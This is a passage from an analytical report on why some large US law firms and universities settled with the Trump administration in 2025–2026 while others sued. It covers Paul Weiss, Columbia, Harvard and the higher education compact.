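Deal lawyers also depend more on the government's goodwill than litigators do. A litigator facing a hostile agency can go to a judge, but it is hard to prove that an agency delayed a merger out of spite. An injunction against an executive order could not protect a deal firm's clients from such delays, and Morley thinks this is partly why quick victories in court did not reassure everyone.

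In *Why Big Law Firms Aren't Standing Together Against Trump's Assault*, Scheiber (2025) cites a recruiting firm's count of partners at the 100 highest-grossing firms who had changed firms since 2018. About 5,700 were deal makers and 2,600 were litigators. These are raw numbers, so part of the gap may exist only because the firms have more deal partners.

The firms' choices fit Morley's account fairly well. He said in Bloomberg Law's *Trump War on Big Law Exposes Wall Street Firms' Soft Underbelly* (7 April 2025) that firms with a lot of deal work were the most exposed, and that the four firms that had settled by then had built their deal practices on stars whom rivals would try to poach. Four days later five more firms settled, including the large deal-making firms Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins and Simpson Thacher, while Susman Godfrey, a litigation firm, sued. Jenner & Block fits less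 well, since it says it does "a lot" of deal work too.

### Who inside the firm decides

A run depends on what each partner does, but someone also has to choose for the whole firm. In *Scrappy or Strategic?*, Nancy Rapoport (2026) uses game theory, without mathematics, to separate two contests. The first is inside the firm, over who decides whether to fight or settle. In the second, the firm chooses between fighting and settling while guessing what other firms will do. Rapoport concludes that Paul Weiss's choice was predictable from the structure and values of large law firms, and that the firms that settled later had taken into account that a united front was "a pipe dream".

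Reporting on Paul Weiss supports her on the first contest. Brad Karp, its chairman, spent years recruiting deal lawyers from rivals, including Scott Barshay, who became head of the corporate department and joined the small group that oversees partners' pay. Barshay saw the firm's activist reputation as a commercial liability, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How a Top Law Firm Went From Standing Up to Trump...*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times. Common Dreams counted 212 equity partners among the firm's more than 1,000 lawyers, and noted that most large firms are run by a still smaller group, which controls the biggest clients. If Paul Weiss works that way, the partners whose departure would do the most damage also had the most say in its decisions.

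Support for settling extended beyond the deal makers. Karen Dunn, a prominent litigator, reportedly urged colleagues to approve the deal and later left to start a new firm with other former partners, according to Bertoni (2025), in *What if the Big Law Firms Hadn't Caved to Trump?*.

Paul Weiss's deal with Trump is also easier to call predictable in hindsight. Strom (2026), in *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*, recalls that in 2018 Karp rallied more than 30 leaders of large firms to help reunite immigrant families that the first Trump administration had separated. Someone who judged the firm by its reputation in early March 2025 would probably have expected it to sue.

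### The case that no firm had to settle

*Fealty Oaths*, a paper apparently by McGowan, takes the opposing view. It uses the trial records of the four lawsuits to document what the orders threatened and why the government lost, and it describes government lawyers who could not answer basic questions about the orders. McGowan argues that Trump made the orders openly illegal on purpose, because their real aim was to frighten lawyers, and that they succeeded. Strom reports that a lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that large firms had stopped accepting new cases from it "due to messaging from the White House", which gives this argument some support.

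After examining the economics of the firms that settled or kept silent, the paper concludes that settling was not economically necessary and that the choice reflected the firms' character. *Unnecessary*, a related paper, adds that firms that gave way can still repair their reputations, since nothing forces them to keep submitting. McGowan was blunter about the firms' character in Bloomberg Tax's *Firms That Did Trump Deals Forgot They Were Law Firms, Says Prof* (2025). He said the settling firms were signalling that "at their essence, they are financial services, financial adviser companies", and he called that a choice.

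The firms' wealth alone does not show that they could have survived. The 100 largest grossed a record $158 billion in 2024, and Kirkland earned $9.25 million per equity partner, according to Lat in *Trump Executive Orders Expose—And Exploit—Biglaw Vulnerability*, but many of the failed firms Morley discusses were also profitable when they closed.

The timing of the settlements is a better argument for McGowan. Eight of the nine firms settled before Trump had signed anything against them, when no contractor yet had to disclose its dealings with them. The five that settled on 11 April could also see that judges were protecting three other firms. Necessity is more plausible for Paul Weiss, which was already under an order and had only one partial court victory as a guide. Karp told colleagues that rivals were "aggressively soliciting our clients and recruiting our attorneys".

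All four firms that sued survived, but this is weak evidence that suing was safe. They may have been more stable to begin with, and a judge protected each of them within four days. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump Attacks Could Have Killed Law Firms, Yale Prof Says*, Morley said that an order that stayed in force after the first court hearing would very probably have killed the firm. No order lasted that long, so nobody can test his claim. He called the decision to sue right but risky, and does not blame the leaders who settled.

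Mark Herrmann, a former partner at an international firm, showed in Above the Law how settling could look sensible even to someone confident of winning. He assumed a 90% chance of victory and thought that defeat would put the firm out of business. Paul Weiss's profits were roughly $1.6 billion a year, so a 10% chance of losing just one year's profit amounts to an expected loss of about $160 million, four times the value of the free legal work the firm promised. The promise was also less costly than it sounds, because by Morley's recollection the firm was already doing about $150 million of free work every year.

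Herrmann leaves out the chance of further demands and overstates what the partners stood to lose, since many could have earned as much at another firm. Associates and support staff, who had no vote, would have found a collapse much harder.

McGowan's and Morley's explanations overlap more than their interviews suggest. Morley thinks that loyalty and friendship, which he calls bonding capital, can persuade partners to stay through a bad period. In 2014 the chairman of Patton Boggs, a firm in serious trouble, asked his partners to promise to stay. About 90% agreed, and almost all of them stayed long enough to complete a merger. A firm that has spent fifteen years hiring stars for money probably has less of this loyalty. As McGowan says, its partners chose that path, but they did so long before they had to decide whether to defy a president.

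### Lawyers and clients after the deals

The firms that settled lost slightly more lawyers than the firms that sued, the opposite of what should have happened if fear of a run was justified. Lat's *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny* uses figures for American offices from SurePoint Legal Insights, which tracks law firm hiring.

| Firm or group | Response | Change in lawyers, 1 March to 8 September 2025 |
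|---|---|---|
| 100 largest firms, average | | −1.7% |
| Nine settling firms, average | settled | −4.9% |
| Other five targets, average | four sued, Covington did neither | −2.8% |
| Milbank | settled | +5% |
| Simpson Thacher | settled | +2% |
| Jenner & Block | sued | 0% |
| Perkins Coie | sued | −8% |
| A&O Shearman | settled | −10% |
| Cadwalader | settled | −11% |

The averages depend on very few firms. Without A&O Shearman and Cadwalader, the settling firms' decline would be about 3.3%, close to the other group's 2.8%. Leaving out Perkins Coie as well would reduce the other group's decline to about 1.5% and widen the gap again. A&O Shearman had announced in September 2024, after a merger, that it would cut a tenth of its partners worldwide. Lat adds that partners collect much of their pay around the end of the year, so some who disliked a deal may have waited to leave. He concludes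 that the deals may have affected the firms' paths without fundamentally changing them.

Milbank fits neither account well. It settled, grew, and was the first large firm to announce midyear bonuses for associates in 2025, so the deal did it no visible harm. But one of its partners, Neal Katyal, was fighting Trump's tariffs in court, which is unexpected for a firm that had decided to be a financial adviser. Perkins Coie won early and on almost every claim, but still shrank by 8%. In Talks On Law's *Trump Orders*, Morley called the outcome "lose-lose", because a firm that wins in court still works under a government that is displeased with it, and cautious clients notice this.

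Paul Weiss kept its deal makers but lost other lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *On The Merits* (2025) reported that the publicised departures by June 2025 were all trial lawyers and that the deal practice was intact. Strom reported that more than 260 lawyers, about a fifth of the firm, left in the year to March 2026, 70% more than in the year before. Associates made up 224 of these departures, up from 128, and accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the increase. Associates seldom take clients with them, so their leaving hurt the firm's reputation and recruitment without starting the spiral that Karp had feared. Hiring also fell by about a quarter. McGowan expects the settling firms to keep filling their graduate classes, because students have debts and the pay is good, but says this does not show that the deals were wise.

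The evidence on clients is thin and shows no mass movement in either direction. Best Law Firms' *How Law Firms Respond to Executive Orders May Cost Them Clients* mentions a move by Microsoft that observers took as a rebuke to firms with deals, though Microsoft said it still worked with Simpson Thacher. The Paul Weiss partner Loretta Lynch, a former attorney general, withdrew from defending McDonald's in a discrimination case shortly before trial, without a public explanation. However, Bloomberg Law's *On The Merits* reported that Latham, Kirkland and A&O Shearman were well placed to profit from Saudi Arabia's plan to invest $1 trillion in the United States. It also reported that several partners had left Cadwalader, some because of its deal.

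### The joint front that never formed

Lawyers in Washington tried privately to organise a common response in March 2025. The Bulwark's *'Disgusted' and 'Betrayed'* reported that only one major firm, Williams & Connolly, had agreed to represent Perkins Coie. That firm mainly litigates against the government, so it had less goodwill to lose. Only about ten of the 100 largest firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie (Amar and Mazzone, 2025, *Why Coordinated Resistance by Law Firms to The Trump Administration's Targeted Executive Orders*). Most large firms stayed silent and neither sued nor settled.

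A firm that stayed silent could recruit a target's partners and clients. It could also hope to benefit from a court victory that another firm paid for, and Lawfare suggested that some settling firms had made the same calculation. They were partly right, because although each ruling protected only the firm that had sued, Strom reported that by March 2026 Trump had targeted no other law firm since the judges acted.

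Luigi Zingales, one of Morley's interviewers, asked why the bar did not disbar lawyers who gave way. Morley answered that each state regulates its own lawyers, and that New York and Alabama would be unlikely to agree. Some firms were also much less exposed than others and may have enjoyed watching rivals suffer.

Antitrust law was probably not what kept the firms from acting together. Amar and Mazzone argue that the First Amendment protects competitors who act together to change what the government does. They rely on a 1961 Supreme Court case about a railroad publicity campaign and a 1982 case about a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. An agreement among firms not to hire each other's partners would be harder to defend than a joint lawsuit, because it would directly restrain competition for lawyers.

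Smaller firms did act together. Nate Eimer of Eimer Stahl, a litigation boutique, helped write a brief for the targeted firms, and more than 800 firms signed briefs supporting Jenner and WilmerHale. It is hard to show that the signatures changed a ruling, because judges had already blocked parts of the orders against both firms, and Amar and Mazzone note that many such briefs only repeat the parties' arguments. The signatures showed, however, that opposition extended well beyond the firms Trump had named.

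The signatories could do little to prevent a run of partner departures, because most were not firms that a star from Paul Weiss would consider joining. Signatures from the richest rivals would have mattered more, but almost none of them signed. Morley said he knew of firms that had decided not to take partners from any firm fighting the administration. He had heard this from corporate clients and named no firm, and a promise made that quietly could not have reassured a chairman deciding whether to sue.

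## Columbia and Harvard: similar demands, opposite answers

On 7 March 2025, the day after President Trump signed his order against Perkins Coie, his administration cancelled $400 million in grants and contracts at Columbia University. Columbia announced its first concessions two weeks later and signed a settlement in July. In April officials sent Harvard University demands similar to those they had made of Columbia, but broader. Harvard refused them and sued.

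The administration gave the same reason for acting against both universities, accusing them of failing to protect Jewish students during protests over the war in Gaza. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Three days before the cut at Columbia, Trump posted that all federal funding "will STOP" for any university that allowed illegal protests, according to the AAUP's *Plaintiffs Statement of Material Facts* (2025).

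The American Association of University Professors sued the government over the cuts at both universities. Its *Extorted Compliance* (2026) is the fullest account of both cases and is openly hostile to the settlements. It acknowledges that complaints of antisemitism were "not always groundless" and that the Biden administration had opened more than a hundred investigations into discrimination based on ancestry, including antisemitism. But Biden's officials investigated before they made agreements, and no administration in the previous 22 years had withheld money on these grounds.

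### Columbia's concessions and its trustees

More than half of the cancelled money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. In its notices to Columbia's researchers, the NIH blamed "unsafe antisemitic actions" at the university but did not accuse anyone who worked on the cancelled projects.

On 13 March three agencies wrote to Katrina Armstrong, Columbia's interim president, with conditions for getting the money back. Among other things, they told Columbia to:

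- abolish the University Judicial Board, which heard student disciplinary cases;
- ban masks;
- give campus safety officers full powers of arrest;
- put the department of Middle Eastern, South Asian and African studies under "academic receivership", meaning that someone from outside would run it.

Columbia had seven days to comply, and compliance would earn it only the start of "formal negotiations".

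On 21 March Columbia agreed to most of this in a softened form. It would ban some masks, hire 36 officers who could make arrests, and move the judicial board under the provost, the university's chief academic officer. A new senior vice provost would supervise the department's curriculum and some of its appointments. Columbia also adopted the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, whose principal author considers it unsuitable for universities. Education Secretary Linda McMahon said the changes could put Columbia "on the right track", but did not promise any money. Columbia had planned some of the changes before the cancellation, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded because of government pressure.

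Armstrong then told about 75 professors on a video call that there would be "no change to masking", no change to admissions and no receivership. Someone leaked the transcript, and she resigned on 28 March. The trustees replaced her with one of their co-chairs, Claire Shipman, a journalist and Columbia graduate.

The trustees also took power from the university senate, an elected body created after the student revolt of 1968. Under Columbia's statutes, the senate had to approve any change to the rules of conduct before the trustees considered it, and its executive committee filled vacancies on the judicial board. Each of the board's five-member panels had to include at least one student. The trustees told a senate committee that they would change the system without the senate's approval, and the new panels would consist only of administrators and professors. The committee admitted that the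 old system might have flaws but replied that the statutes did not allow "revision by Trustee fiat". Columbia began making the changes in June.

By May the trustees were also reviewing the university senate's wider role in student affairs, which the administration had not asked them to do. A Republican-led congressional committee had accused the senate of obstructing discipline. Some trustees agreed, and probably saw the federal pressure partly as an opportunity to change the senate's role.

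### The July settlement

Ten Columbia officials, including Shipman, negotiated with the administration in Washington, and Columbia announced the settlement on 23 July. It confirmed the promises made in March and agreed to:

- pay the government $200 million over three years, and put another $21 million into a fund for employees who had experienced antisemitism;
- give the government data on accepted and rejected applicants, including their race, grades and test scores;
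- report every suspension or expulsion of a student on a visa;
- hire and admit people on "merit", without using personal statements as an indirect way of considering race;
- pay for a monitor who can audit admissions, demand documents and interview staff.

In return, the government closed its civil rights investigations and agreed to restore the "vast majority" of the grants.

Shipman argued that Columbia had protected its research and its independence. She said that it "retains control over its academic and operational decisions" and that the government had gained no authority to dictate whom Columbia hired or admitted, or what its academics said. The university also had evidence of a real problem, because a survey that Shipman published in June found that a majority of Jewish students felt unaccepted because of their religious identity. Muslim students were also much less comfortable than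 their peers, and several professors argued that the results showed a badly managed political conflict more than a crisis of antisemitism.

Critics at Columbia doubted that this control would survive in practice. Lawyers at its Knight First Amendment Institute wrote that vague terms and heavy reporting duties gave the government continuing leverage, because it could sue whenever it found compliance unsatisfactory. An AAUP lawyer similarly said that officials could interpret the word "merit" as they liked. David Pozen, a Columbia law professor, objected that the government had cut off money that Congress had approved, without following the procedure that Congress required. He called the agreement the legal form of "an extortion scheme".

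Shipman's claim accurately describes the formal terms. Whether it holds in practice depends on how the monitor and the Justice Department use their powers, and there is little public evidence of that so far. In July 2026 Columbia appointed a liaison for Jewish life under the agreement, according to Israel National News' *Columbia fulfills Trump admin settlement, naming new Jewish life liaison* (2026). In an August 2025 survey by Columbia's AAUP chapter, 73.5% of the professors who replied said their speech or teaching in class had changed over the previous eighteen months. That period began more than a year before the cuts, so the survey cannot isolate the settlement's effect.

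### Harvard's refusal

On 31 March 2025 the administration put $255.6 million of Harvard's contracts and $8.7 billion of its grants under review. Three days later the antisemitism task force told Harvard to end its diversity programmes, stop considering race in admissions and hiring, and cooperate with immigration orders. In a longer letter on 11 April, officials demanded government oversight of hiring and admissions and changes to how Harvard governed itself. The government would judge whether Harvard had complied, and audits would continue until at least the end of 2028.

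*American Association of University Professors*, the case file compiled by Melasi and Chen (2025), shows that the AAUP and its Harvard chapter sued the same day and asked for an emergency order. On 14 April Harvard announced that it would not comply, and the task force froze more than $2 billion in grants and contracts. Harvard filed its own suit on 21 April, and the court handled the two suits together. In May McMahon told Harvard that it would receive no new grants, and a week later agencies terminated the frozen ones.

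The AAUP says that Harvard won "with the prodding and leadership of its faculty". The timing is consistent with this, since the professors sued ten days before the university did. But Harvard had to answer the letter of 11 April whatever its professors did, and it refused within three days. The faculty suit may have made refusal easier to defend on campus, though no public evidence shows that it changed the decision.

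### The civil rights case in court

Title VI lets the government cut off funding to a university that discriminates, but only after it has sought voluntary compliance, offered a hearing and made formal findings. It must also limit the cut to the programme at fault. The government had done none of this at Harvard. In the district court, it defended the freeze as a legitimate response to antisemitism on campus, and it had some evidence. *Joint Appendix Part I* (2026) lists the final report of Harvard's own task force on antisemitism and anti-Israeli bias as part of the court record. Harvard published that report on 29 April 2025, two weeks after the freeze, so agencies could have relied on it for the terminations in May but not for the freeze.

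On 3 September, Burroughs (2025), a federal district judge in Boston, ruled for both Harvard and its AAUP chapter in *Memorandum and Order*. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2025), she found that the government had violated the First Amendment and Title VI and had acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasoned explanations.

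Burroughs wrote that the president was right to fight antisemitism by lawful means and that Harvard "was wrong to tolerate hateful behavior for as long as it did", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. But she did not believe that concern about antisemitism explained the freeze. The agencies had looked at "little, if any, data" about antisemitism at Harvard and had ignored the changes Harvard was already making. They had not asked whether the scientists losing money had done anything wrong, or weighed the value of any particular grant. She called the stated reason "a smokescreen" and concluded that the government was punishing Harvard for refusing its demands.

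The final order of 20 October bars the government from freezing Harvard's money because of protected speech, or because of alleged discrimination unless it follows the Title VI procedure, according to a case summary by Abufarha and Waugh (2025). The government could still lawfully withhold funds if it investigated, held a hearing and proved a violation.

### Further pressure and failed talks

The grants were only one of several levers, and the government kept using others after it lost in court:

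- **Foreign students.** In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security tried to revoke Harvard's permission to enrol them, and Trump then issued a proclamation against their entry. Burroughs blocked both measures.
- **Student aid and new grants.** Sixteen days after the September ruling, the Education Department told Harvard to pay students their federal aid first and claim it back later, and to post a $36 million bond. Later that month the health department began a process that could bar Harvard from all new federal grants.
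- **Lawsuits.** In February 2026 the Justice Department sued Harvard for allegedly failing to cooperate with an investigation of admissions. In March it sued again, alleging that Harvard had been indifferent to antisemitism, and sought to recover billions of dollars.
- **Investigations.** The Education Department opened two more civil rights investigations in March. A further one, into financial aid for Chinese students, followed in July, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Files a Brief in Federal Funding Case* (2026).

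A judge dismissed the antisemitism suit in August 2026, and the government appealed later that month. The government used the suit to try to make its civil rights case directly, without the freeze, and so far that has failed too.

Reports of settlement talks continued into 2026. On 2 February the New York Times reported that the administration had dropped its demand that Harvard pay $200 million, the sum Columbia had agreed to pay the government. About six hours later Trump called the report wrong and said he would seek $1 billion. This gave Harvard a reason to hesitate, because a university cannot easily estimate what a deal will cost when the president might change the terms within a day.

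### The appeal

The government appealed the funding ruling in December 2025 and changed its main argument. Jonathan Shaw's *Government Seeks to Move Funding Case to Contracts Court*, in Harvard Magazine, describes an appeal brief in which the government treats the grants as contracts it may end when they no longer fit its priorities. Disputes over money owed under federal contracts belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court in Washington. The government also concedes in the brief that some of its 11 April demands, such as oversight of hiring and admissions, touched protected speech, but adds that "the overwhelming majority of the proposals did not".

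Three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 5 October 2026. Michael Velchik, for the government, told them there was "no First Amendment right to money". He relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's August 2025 opinion in a case about NIH grants. She had written that district courts could hear challenges to an agency's policy documents but that challenges to terminated grants belonged in the claims court. Paul Clement, who represents Harvard as well as the law firms, replied that Harvard wanted an order against future retaliation, which the claims court cannot give, rather than a refund.

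Barrett's distinction makes this argument stronger than the one the government lost with in 2025, and it would let the government win without defending its motives. The judges seemed sceptical, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). Judge Sandra Lynch pointed out that there had been no findings or investigation, and suggested that the administration wanted to avoid the law and facts. Velchik accepted that district courts can hear First Amendment claims (Moody, *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings*, 2026). The dispute is therefore mainly about whether they can also restore the money.

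The same judges heard the foreign students case the next day. They questioned whether they needed to rule, since Trump's proclamation had expired more than ten months earlier, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Questions Need To Rule On Expired Harvard Visa Ban*. The court does not appear to have decided either appeal by early December 2026.

Harvard had wide public support by July 2026. The Georgetown Law Litigation Tracker lists fourteen outside briefs filed in the week after Harvard filed its own that month. The groups behind them included American colleges and universities, Boston's teaching hospitals, the Jewish Council for Public Affairs and an association of Columbia alumni. That support came too late to explain Harvard's refusal in April 2025.

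### What might explain the difference

Money is the simplest explanation. The AAUP takes Columbia's figures from Columbia's 2024 accounts, and Harvard's revenue and research income come from Harvard's accounts for the same year.

| | Columbia | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money cut off | $400 million | $2.7 billion |
| Yearly revenue | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Government grants per year | $1.3 billion (20% of revenue) | about $0.7 billion (11%, federal research only) |
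| Wealth | $19.8 billion in net assets | $53 billion endowment |
| Days from the cut to the deal or ruling | 138 | 142 |

The sum cut at Harvard is far larger than its yearly federal income because the grants ran for several years. In an ordinary year, Columbia relied on government grants for roughly twice as large a share of its revenue as Harvard did, and it had much less wealth to replace them. Donors restrict how a university can use much of its endowment, but a large endowment still makes it easier to borrow and to pay researchers for a while. Harvard's wealth mattered because the university went almost five months without a court order protecting its grants, whereas each law firm that sued had one within four days.

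Wealth also fits the wider pattern fairly well. The AAUP lists nine universities where the administration froze money in 2025.

| University | Frozen ($ million) | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 2,700 | University and faculty sued |
| Cornell | 1,000 | Settled |
| Northwestern | 790 | Settled |
| UCLA | 589 | Faculty sued |
| Brown | 510 | Settled |
| Columbia | 400 | Settled |
| Princeton | 210 | Neither sued nor settled; half restored |
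| Pennsylvania | 175 | Settled |
| Duke | 108 | Neither sued nor settled |
| Total | 6,482 | |

The Cavalier Daily's *Where does U.Va.'s DOJ agreement stand...* (2026) compares the five settlements in the table with the University of Virginia's. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill later became the seventh to settle, according to *Tracking the Trump administration's deals with colleges* (Unglesbee, Spitalniak and Schwartz, 2025). Harvard and Princeton, which have the largest endowments of the nine, have not settled. But Duke has not settled either, and it is less wealthy than Pennsylvania, which did.

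The government also demanded more of some universities than of others. The University of Pennsylvania got $175 million back for concessions about transgender athletes, including removing one swimmer from its records, and it paid no fine. The March demands at Columbia were more intrusive but still mostly concerned discipline, policing and one department, and its leaders could present many of the changes as reforms they already wanted. Officials asked Harvard for continuing oversight of whom it hired and admitted, which is very hard for a university to accept while claiming to govern itself. The breadth of the demands also helped Harvard in court, as the government's later concession about protected speech shows. The difference in demands explains Columbia's decision in March better than its decision in July, when it accepted conditions on hiring and admissions too. By then it had spent four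 months conceding, and going to court would have meant reversing course.

Columbia also had to decide first. When its deadline arrived, the only comparable victory was Perkins Coie's emergency order, which was eight days old and did not involve grants. Harvard could see that Columbia had made large concessions three weeks earlier and still did not have its money. Princeton's president, Christopher Eisgruber, was warning publicly that concessions would lead only to more concessions. Columbia alumni later feared that the July settlement would make it harder for other universities to resist, and five more did settle. Columbia's March concessions may have made Harvard more willing to resist, although no public record shows what Harvard's governing board discussed.

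The AAUP puts more weight on who governs. According to its Columbia chapter, 10 of the 19 trustees in early 2026 had close ties to finance and only one held an academic post. The board chooses its own new members, and the AAUP argues that the board could no longer understand professors and students. Without a matching count for Harvard, this does not show that the two boards differed. Both boards met in private, so secrecy does not distinguish them either. Stable leadership is a more plausible difference. Harvard had a permanent president, Alan Garber, while Columbia had an interim president who resigned during the crisis and was replaced by an acting president from the board.

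Columbia's professors fought the cuts through the AAUP and the American Federation of Teachers, which sued on 25 March, four days after the university had made its concessions. A judge denied them a preliminary injunction and then dismissed the case for lack of standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show an injury of their own that the court can remedy. Columbia, which held the grants, had not joined the suit. At Harvard, an AAUP chapter making similar claims won alongside the university. Different judges decided the two cases, so the university's participation may not fully explain the different outcomes, but a faculty suit is more likely to fail when the institution that lost the money does not sue.

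### What each had kept and lost by late 2026

Columbia waited 138 days for an agreement and Harvard 142 for a ruling, so settling did not get Columbia its money back noticeably faster than suing did for Harvard. Columbia's settlement is more secure because no appeals court can undo it, and it ended the existing investigations. Its price of $221 million is about a sixth of what the university receives from government in a year. Columbia also accepted a monitor with access to its staff and records, regular reporting on applicants and foreign students, and a senate with less control over discipline.

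The settlement did not protect Columbia from every later measure. On 6 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would stop sending serving officers to graduate programmes at Harvard. Three weeks later he extended the ban to fourteen other institutions, including Columbia and Brown, which had both paid to settle. The ban matters much less than the loss of research grants.

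Harvard has kept control of its admissions, hiring and governance, and has paid the government nothing to settle. It still enrols foreign students, and the court order restored more than $2.6 billion in research funding, according to *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026). But Harvard has also made some limited changes in the direction the government wanted while denouncing the pressure, as Stoll (2026) observes in *Harvard Has No Entitlement to Federal Billions, Federal Lawyer Tells Appeals Court*, written for a conservative outlet. Burroughs also noted Harvard's reforms and counted them in its favour.

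The fight has still been expensive. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026) reports that strong investment returns and donations helped Harvard end its 2026 financial year with a small surplus, but that the drop in federal research support and the increase in the endowment tax were much larger than that surplus. Congress raised the tax in 2025 for wealthy private universities generally, so Harvard could not have avoided it by settling. Whether Harvard keeps the restored grants still depends on the First Circuit. If the judges send the dispute to the claims court, Harvard could seek payment under its contracts but would lose the order that stops the government from freezing the money again.

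## The 2025 higher education compact and the faculty lawsuits

By 1 October 2025 only three universities had settled with the administration: Columbia, Brown and the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). On that day officials sent nine universities the same draft agreement, the "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education". Seven refused it within three weeks, including Penn and Brown, even though both had made deals in July.

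### What the compact required and offered

According to Duke Law's *Trump Administration's "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education"*, the draft offered preferential access to federal grants, contracts and student aid. In exchange, a university would have to:

- ignore race, sex and political views in admissions and hiring, and require a standardised admissions test;
- limit foreign students to 15% of undergraduates, with no more than 5% from one country;
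- freeze tuition for American students for five years;
- define gender by biological sex;
- restructure or close units that "belittle or punish conservative ideas";
- stop employees from speaking for the university on political events that do not directly affect it.

The compact's benefits were vague. Steptoe's *Update on the Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education* quotes a promise of "substantial and meaningful federal grants" and of higher overhead payments "where feasible".

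The penalties were more precise. The Justice Department would decide whether a university had broken the agreement. A violator would lose the benefits for at least a year, or two years after a second violation. It would also have to return all the federal money it received in the year of the violation, and any private gifts that donors wanted back. Joseph Fishkin, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argued that these penalties were the real purpose of the document. The government cannot simply cut off money to which a university is legally entitled, but a university that signed would give the Justice Department that power by contract.

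### The case for signing

The fullest defence of the compact came from Peter Wood, president of the National Association of Scholars, which campaigns against what it sees as left-wing politics in universities. In *Why Universities Should Welcome (and Sign) Trump's Compact*, Wood (2025) argued that parts of the compact only restated existing law, such as the ban on racial preferences, and that any university acting in good faith could easily carry out most of it. He would not have singled out conservatives for protection, and he thinks institutional neutrality is impossible, but he believed the two sides could work out such flaws. He warned that universities that refused to sign would be defending policies most Americans reject.

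Supporters also defended the compact on behalf of taxpayers. America First Policy Institute's *Creating a New Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education* (2026) presents the terms as what the public may expect in return for the more than $200 billion it invests in colleges. This argument is reasonable for conditions on what a grant pays for, but weaker for conditions on a whole university's hiring, admissions and speech, which the unconstitutional conditions doctrine may forbid. Wood replied that the compact could not override the Constitution, but his summary of its enforcement section mentions only an annual certification and an opinion poll, not the repayment of federal money.

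Some critics shared the compact's aims. *Trump's Higher Ed "Compact" Meets Resistance—and Opportunity?* (Barbaro Simovski, 2025) quotes Frederick Hess of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, who called the ends "admirable" but saw no obvious legal basis for the conditions. Danielle Allen, a Harvard professor, opposed signing but wanted strong universities to form a coalition and negotiate their own package of reforms.

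### Seven refusals and no known signature

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) refused first, on 10 October. Its president, Sally Kornbluth, wrote that MIT already met many of the standards but wanted to compete for money "without preferences". Brown, Penn and the University of Southern California (USC) followed, and The Cavalier Daily's *LIVE TRACKER* (2025) counted four refusals by 16 October. Virginia and Dartmouth refused over the next few days, and Arizona on 20 October, the deadline for comments.

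The other two, Vanderbilt and the University of Texas, neither signed nor refused. Vanderbilt's chancellor said he would keep sending the administration his views and that research awards should depend on merit alone, according to Axios' *Colleges turn down Trump's "compact" agreement offer*. The chairman of the Texas regents had said the university was "honored" by the invitation. Wood reported that Texas had accepted, but AAUP's *Defeating Trump's "Loyalty Oath" Compacts* says Texas let the deadline pass and stayed silent.

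In mid-October Trump opened the offer to every American college. New College of Florida, Grand Canyon University and Valley Forge Military College said they were willing to sign, and New College announced that it would "happily be the first". Suncoast Searchlight reported that New College was later planning to raise out-of-state tuition by 15%, which would be hard to reconcile with the compact's five-year tuition freeze. No institution appears to have signed a final agreement by early December 2026. The American Council on Education's *Department of Education Issues National Call to Action for Campuses* (2026) calls the compact "unsuccessful".

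Education Secretary Linda McMahon said in January 2026 that her department was writing a new version of the compact, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. The letter she sent to colleges on 3 August was much milder. It asked each college to publish a statement of its commitments to reform by the end of the year, and Deseret News (2026) found no explicit threat to withhold money. The department had drafted the letter with the Association of American Universities and several university presidents, according to Steptoe & Johnson's *Education Department Issues 'National Call to Action' to University Leaders*. Two unions still called it "Compact 2.0" (AFT, 2026), but a college can answer this letter without giving the Justice Department any new power.

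### Why Penn and Brown changed their answer

In July the government was holding $510 million of Brown's money and $175 million of Penn's, and both universities settled to get it back. In October it offered them an advantage in future grant competitions if they signed the compact, so they would lose no money immediately by refusing. Virginia's conduct suggests this difference mattered a great deal. Its interim president, Paul Mahoney, turned down the compact and less than a week later signed an agreement with the Justice Department, which had been investigating the university. Virginia paid nothing but agreed to follow the attorney general's guidance on diversity programmes. Cornell and Northwestern, which both had money frozen, settled in November.

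A nervous university president could read the compact as a threat to existing grants as well as an offer of rewards, because one clause said universities were free to choose other values if they chose "to forego federal benefits". Harvard had also won in court in September, after Brown made its July deal. Fortune (2025) reported that the July deal affirmed Brown's academic freedom, that the compact offered no such protection, and that Brown gave this difference as one of its reasons for refusing.

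Asking nine universities at once probably made refusal somewhat safer because, as in the coalition model, each refusal left the government with more targets to punish. On 15 October MIT was still the only one to have refused, but three others had joined it by the end of the next day. The approaching deadline could also explain this timing. Institutions that face the same demand at once also do not always refuse together. In March 2025 the Education Department opened investigations into 45 colleges over their links with the PhD Project, a charity that supports doctoral students from underrepresented groups. Within a year 31 had agreed to cut ties with it.

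Refusing the compact was also easy in practice. Fishkin pointed out that university leaders could defeat it by doing nothing, and Texas and Vanderbilt showed that they did not even need to send a letter of refusal. Doing nothing would not have worked for Columbia in March, because its $400 million would have stayed cancelled.

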